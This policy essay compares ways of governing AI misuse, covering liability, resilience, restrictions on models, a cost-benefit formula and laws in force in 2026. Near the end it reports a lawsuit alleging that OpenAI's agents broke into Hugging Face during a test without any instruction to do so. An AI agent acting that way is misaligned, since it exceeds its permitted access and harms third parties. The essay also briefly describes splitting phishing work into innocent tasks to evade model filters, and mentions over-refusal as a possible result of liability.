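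Free speech is another objection to restricting models. The firm thinks the First Amendment probably protects what AI systems produce. Others could extend the argument to the models themselves, since an American appeals court held during the encryption disputes that source code is speech. But a model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody reads, and courts have not settled whether publishing them also counts as speech. Punishing users raises free speech problems too. Curl and Rozenshtein report that federal courts blocked laws against election deepfakes in California and Hawaii because they were broad enough to discourage parody and satire.

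### Strengthening what criminals attack

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, also oppose most restrictions on models. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue for resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, rather than reliance on prosecutors. Like after-the-fact enforcement, resilience doesn't restrict the model, but governments and companies have to build it before an attack.

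Their main argument is that a model lacks the context to tell whether a request is harmful, which is also why filters struggle with fraudulent messages. In a phishing attack, which tricks people into revealing a password, a criminal can split the job into innocent-looking tasks, such as collecting public profiles, picking out one company's employees and writing them persuasive emails. Email providers and web browsers are better placed to spot suspicious patterns and block fake websites, and those defences work just as well if a person wrote the email.

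They apply the same reasoning to biological weapons, where they would screen DNA orders and track dangerous materials. These controls also apply before any harm occurs, so their objection is to where controls are placed, not to acting in advance.

Narayanan and Kapoor particularly object to nonproliferation, the policy of keeping powerful AI in few hands. If a country's safety depends on nonproliferation, one stolen model or one cheaper training method could suddenly remove that protection. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they say the best models are at most a few months ahead of publicly available ones. To maintain that gap, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and even paid access to closed ones. They fear the government's demands would then keep growing.

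A law of this kind can be narrowed. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to put any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version Congress eventually passed covered only people who knowingly helped with a crime.

The two researchers accept that limiting access to the most advanced models might help in the short run, and they regard voluntary testing before release as a mild measure. They also admit that governments have done little to build resilience, because it needs many agencies, legislators and companies to work together. This is a serious problem for their position, because if a government leaves models unrestricted and then fails to help hospitals secure their computers, patients get neither kind of protection.

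Kapoor and Narayanan count the lack of costs to AI companies as an advantage of resilience, but this leaves hospitals, schools and taxpayers to pay for protection against misuse of those companies' products. One answer is that hospitals need secure computers anyway, since criminals attacked them long before AI.

### Restrictions that wear out

Helen Toner, the policy researcher who coined the term "adaptation buffer", agrees that restrictions cannot last but sees more value in the delay they create. Her *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* responds to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and adding technical safeguards. Toner accepts that such terrorists exist and that one attack could be catastrophic, but she objects that the restrictions would become less effective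 and more intrusive.

The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of matching an older model's abilities falls quickly. If the first model able to help a beginner attack a power grid cost $100 million to train, and the cost of matching it fell tenfold each year, another developer could match it for $10 million after one year and $10,000 after four. Officials who monitor only the most expensive training runs can keep track of the newest models, because few companies can afford to build them. But to keep a particular ability from terrorists, they would have to watch more people every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until anyone with a large plot of land was a suspect because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

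She would therefore use the delay to prepare. Once a leading model shows a dangerous ability, governments could stockpile protective equipment and improve disease monitoring, or help power companies secure their networks, before the ability becomes widely available. She supports limited measures to lengthen this period, such as keeping new abilities private for months or years before anyone publishes an open equivalent.

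A buffer helps only if it is long enough to prepare defenses. The six-to-seven-month lag in cybersecurity gives a browser maker time to fix many flaws, but a government could not build a vaccine factory in that time. Toner concedes that AI may advance too fast for her plan to prevent catastrophe. She also warns that someone may discover how to make models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

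### From capability to harm to response

Markus Anderljung and Julian Hazell of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford are more willing to restrict models. In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023), they describe misuse as a chain in which a person needs capabilities, some from AI and some from elsewhere, the misuse causes harm by some route, and other people respond. With a fake nude picture, for instance, a developer can make its model bad at drawing naked bodies, a platform can stop the picture from spreading, and a court can punish the person who made it.

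Another response to misuse is to change the system that was abused. In 2019 a Harvard student used an early language model to send 1,001 comments to a public consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme. Officials took the comments seriously until he revealed that the model had written them. The federal government's comment website later added tests to distinguish people from software.

Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer measures late in the chain because more facts are known by then. A court can look at what someone did with an email, but only the request is available when the model writes it. They would restrict capabilities when later measures are not enough, the potential harm is high and a targeted restriction exists. The journal version, *Protecting society from AI misuse* (Anderljung, Hazell and von Knebel, 2025), is slightly more cautious, adding that such restrictions are warranted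 "in some circumstances".

Anderljung and Hazell apply these conditions to MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program that normally penalised toxic molecules. In 2021 two researchers reversed that setting, and within hours an ordinary laptop had listed more than 40,000 toxins, including some the program predicted would be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Because poison gas is hard to defend against and can kill many people, Anderljung and Hazell would offer such programs only as an online service that withholds the most toxic results from unapproved users. However, the researchers used public data and software, so others could build their own version. Anderljung and Hazell think controls on making the chemicals probably matter more.

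They reach a different conclusion about phishing, where they think better defences for recipients may be the most effective measure. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend something similar. The disagreement is mostly about rare and very serious harms.

A company can keep a record of its model's output, or add a hidden mark to it, so that police with a warrant can trace a fraudulent message to an account. This raises p, the chance of punishment, without restricting anyone's use of the model, though honest users lose some privacy. People who mainly want to punish users would probably find this the easiest duty on developers to accept.

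### A formula for judging a restriction

Anderljung and Hazell score a restriction by multiplying two ratios:

**Score = value ratio × targetedness ratio**

Value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

Targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught) × (average effect on a caught misuse ÷ average effect on a caught use)

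"Uses" here means lawful uses. A score above 1 means that the restriction prevents more harm than the lawful value it destroys.

Suppose there is one misuse for every 1,000 uses, and each misuse does 5,000 times as much harm as a use does good. The value ratio is then 5. If a filter completely blocks 90% of misuses and 3% of uses, its targetedness ratio is 30. The score is their product, 150. If each use is worth $1, the filter destroys $30 of value per 1,000 uses and prevents $4,500 of harm.

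If a misuse does only 20 times as much harm as a legitimate use does good, the same filter prevents $18 of harm but still costs $30. Its score is 0.6, so people would be better off without it. A filter that makes sense for questions about dangerous viruses may therefore be a mistake for rude emails, even if it is equally accurate at both.

The last part of the targetedness ratio accounts for displacement. If nine in ten blocked misusers do the same harm with another tool, the scores fall to 15 and 0.06. Honest users can also adapt. If they only have to reword a request and lose a tenth of its value, while blocked misusers give up, the scores rise to 1,500 and 6, and the second filter becomes worth having.

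The 2023 paper also defines targetedness in words, but this definition inverts the ratio in the formula. It divides the percentage fall in the value of lawful use by the percentage fall in harm. By that definition, the filter's targetedness would be one-thirtieth, its score would be about 0.17 instead of 150, and making the filter more accurate would lower its score. Anderljung and Hazell must have meant the formula, because they treat a high ratio as desirable elsewhere in the paper.

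### What the formula leaves out

A ratio doesn't show how much money is at stake. Preventing $4,500 of harm for $30 is an excellent bargain, but $4,500 won't cover the salary of the engineer who maintains the filter. Anderljung and Hazell discuss such fixed costs, but their formula doesn't include them.

A filter can also have a high score and still be too strict. Suppose the developer tightens the first filter so that it catches 91% of misuses and 10% of uses. The score is still 45.5, but the stricter filter prevents only $50 more harm per 1,000 uses than the original and destroys $70 more value. A regulator who checked only whether the score was above 1 would approve the stricter filter.

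The score depends on what other protection exists. If email providers already stop 80% of the harm, a filter on the model can prevent only the remaining 20%, so its score falls from 150 to 30. A government choosing between the two protections would need to compare their costs as well as check that each is worthwhile by itself.

The hardest problem is estimating the numbers. A company can sample its customers' requests to estimate how many are fraudulent, but nobody can do the same for pandemics that terrorists might cause with AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of such risks have no sound basis, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from, and forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. If the assumed harm is 1,000 times too high, a score of 150 should be 0.15. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would still be useful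 if the assumptions behind them proved wrong.

That is a good argument against an expensive licensing system that only a high estimate of the risk could justify, but it is less persuasive against a cheap filter on a few dangerous topics. Leaving a model unrestricted also depends on a judgement about the risk, even if nobody puts a number on it.

### Copies that nobody can recall

The formula compares costs and benefits at one moment, but some decisions are much easier to reverse than others. A company that runs a model on its own computers can later add a filter or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up those options, because each download is a complete copy that works without the developer. Even if the developer deletes the original file, the copies remain, and anyone who has one can post it again.

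The developer also cannot make people install a safer version or keep the safeguards on. Anderljung and Hazell point out that users could switch off the safety filter in early versions of Stable Diffusion by deleting a few lines of code.

This is a reason to test a model before publishing its weights, even for someone who normally prefers to wait for evidence of harm. Suppose testing would delay a release by six months, at a cost of $500 million in lost benefits, and would have a 5% chance of revealing a dangerous ability in time to prevent $20 billion of harm. Testing would then save $1 billion on average, twice what it costs. But if there is an 80% chance that another developer will publish an equally capable model regardless, the average saving falls to $200 million, and the delay is no longer worthwhile.

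Irreversibility is therefore a problem for both sides. People who would rely on prosecution cannot count on changing course later, because if prosecutors cannot cope, legislators can restrict future models but not the copies already on people's computers. Prosecution is also harder when a criminal runs the model himself, because no company has a record of his requests.

Restrictions on AI models have to stop every developer, because a single published model is enough to make misuse possible. Several of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which an American legislature cannot bar from publishing. It could stop American websites from hosting the files, but copies would remain available elsewhere. A national restriction may therefore delay misuse only until a foreign developer catches up.

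a16z warns that developers will stop publishing weights if they may have to pay for what strangers do with them, and some probably would. That would hurt defenders who use open-weight models to find flaws and researchers who study how models work. But for a model that could help someone make a pandemic virus, the rule is meant to discourage publication. A sensible rule would distinguish between these models by what they can do, which requires someone to test them before release.

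### Leaving developers to the courts

A government that leaves misuse by users to the police must still decide whether to give developers rules in advance or make them pay after someone is hurt. Two law professors debated this choice for companies in general a decade ago. Galle's *In Praise of Ex Ante Regulation* (2015) argued that making companies pay afterwards can carry prohibitive costs for society, especially when their liability is limited. Kyle Logue of the University of Michigan, whom Galle had criticised, defended such payments in some cases.

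Logue's *In Praise of (Some) Ex Post Regulation* argues that acting after harm is easier for the government because it can measure the damage instead of predicting it. This is a considerable advantage with AI because officials have trouble predicting what next year's models will do. Logue thinks the case is strongest when a company knows more about its risks than the government does and can afford to pay for the resulting harm.

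The largest AI developers meet these conditions for fraud and most break-ins, but nobody meets them for a pandemic. A developer with $200 billion that helped cause $10 trillion of harm could pay for only 2% of it. Small developers could pay for much less, and Logue accepts that rules or charges imposed in advance work better on companies that could not pay for the harm.

Galle adds that managers may ignore a penalty that comes after they leave the company, and Logue calls this a serious limitation. Companies may also lobby to cancel penalties before they have to pay. One possible solution is compulsory insurance. Logue argues that insurance turns liability after harm into a form of advance regulation, because an insurer charges a risky company more from the start.

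In 2024 Gabriel Weil, another law professor, applied this reasoning to AI. He proposed that developers of the most advanced models pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful, and that they be required to carry insurance. Courts would also increase the damages in smaller cases to account for the risk of disasters too large for anyone to pay for. For example, if a model contributed to a $10 million incident, and one in 1,000 such incidents could be expected to become a $100 billion disaster, the court would add $100 million to the damages. The developer would then have a reason to prevent the disaster.

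Weil's proposal would work best for dangers that cause smaller incidents before a disaster. A terrorist who used AI to make a pandemic virus might succeed without any earlier incident for a court to punish. The court would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster, which regulators find just as difficult. And when a criminal deliberately misuses a model, the developer can argue that the criminal's choice caused the harm.

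Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers would make AI much safer, because insurers have had limited success in cybersecurity, where they struggled to learn which precautions prevented break-ins. A company that expects a lawsuit also has a reason not to write down what went wrong. a16z asks that developers not face extra liability for anticipating misuse or reporting failures. That protection seems reasonable as long as it doesn't also shield developers from liability for the failure itself.

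The rest of a16z's proposal would leave developers with little risk of liability. Courts would presume that users are liable for what they asked a model to produce, unless the developer was clearly at fault, for instance because it designed the product for wrongdoing. Lawmakers would consider capping damages, and each defendant would pay only for its own share of the blame. If a fraudster abroad were 90% responsible for a $1 million loss and the developer 10%, the victim could collect at most $100,000 from the developer. Since a16z also opposes most duties on developers before harm occurs, preventing misuse would depend mainly on the threat of prosecuting users, which is often weak for fraud and hacking.

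The firm is right that unlimited liability would also do harm. A developer liable for every crime committed with its model would refuse whole categories of harmless requests, just as a platform liable for every illegal post would delete lawful ones. Requiring specific precautions avoids some of this harm, because a developer that has taken them is not liable for every crime its customers commit.

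### What the law requires in late 2026

California is one of two American states that have chosen to require disclosure rather than restrict AI models. In September 2025 its governor signed SB 53, which makes developers of highly advanced models publish transparency and safety reports, as The Daily Upside's *Silicon Valley's Most Prestigious VC Pitches AI Regulatory Ideas to Congress* describes. The law took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties and must explain how they assess and reduce the risk of catastrophes. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

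California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation even if nobody was hurt, which makes the fine an act-based sanction. The law applies before harm occurs, but it does not require anyone to get the state's permission to release a model, and it does not limit what a model can do or who can use it.

New York's RAISE Act is similar and is due to take effect in January 2027. It gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident, and fines can reach $3 million for repeated violations. The legislature's original version would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban was the act's clearest restriction on models, but the governor and legislators dropped it in the final agreement.

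The computing threshold in California's law makes the newest and largest models easy to identify. But if a developer later reproduces the same dangerous ability with less computing power, its model may fall below the threshold. Toner describes this problem.

The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, including from misuse, and to protect the models against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, including to developers who publish their models' weights. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its sale in the EU, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. Restricting a dangerous model before anyone misuses it is full advance control.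 It would work much better on a company that sells access to its model than on weights that Europeans have already downloaded.

American states have also sued after harm, with eight state attorneys general suing OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida in June, according to Tech Policy Press. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replies that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections". Only some of these allegations involve misuse, since a person who receives dangerous medical advice has not tried to hurt anyone. If the states win, a court could order OpenAI to change its product, which would also protect people who have not yet been harmed.

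California brought its own suit on 16 November over a July security test in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. No customer had told them to do it, so this was not misuse either. But the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. If a court accepts that argument, victims of deliberate break-ins are likely to make it too, because a developer can also foresee that some of its customers will be criminals.
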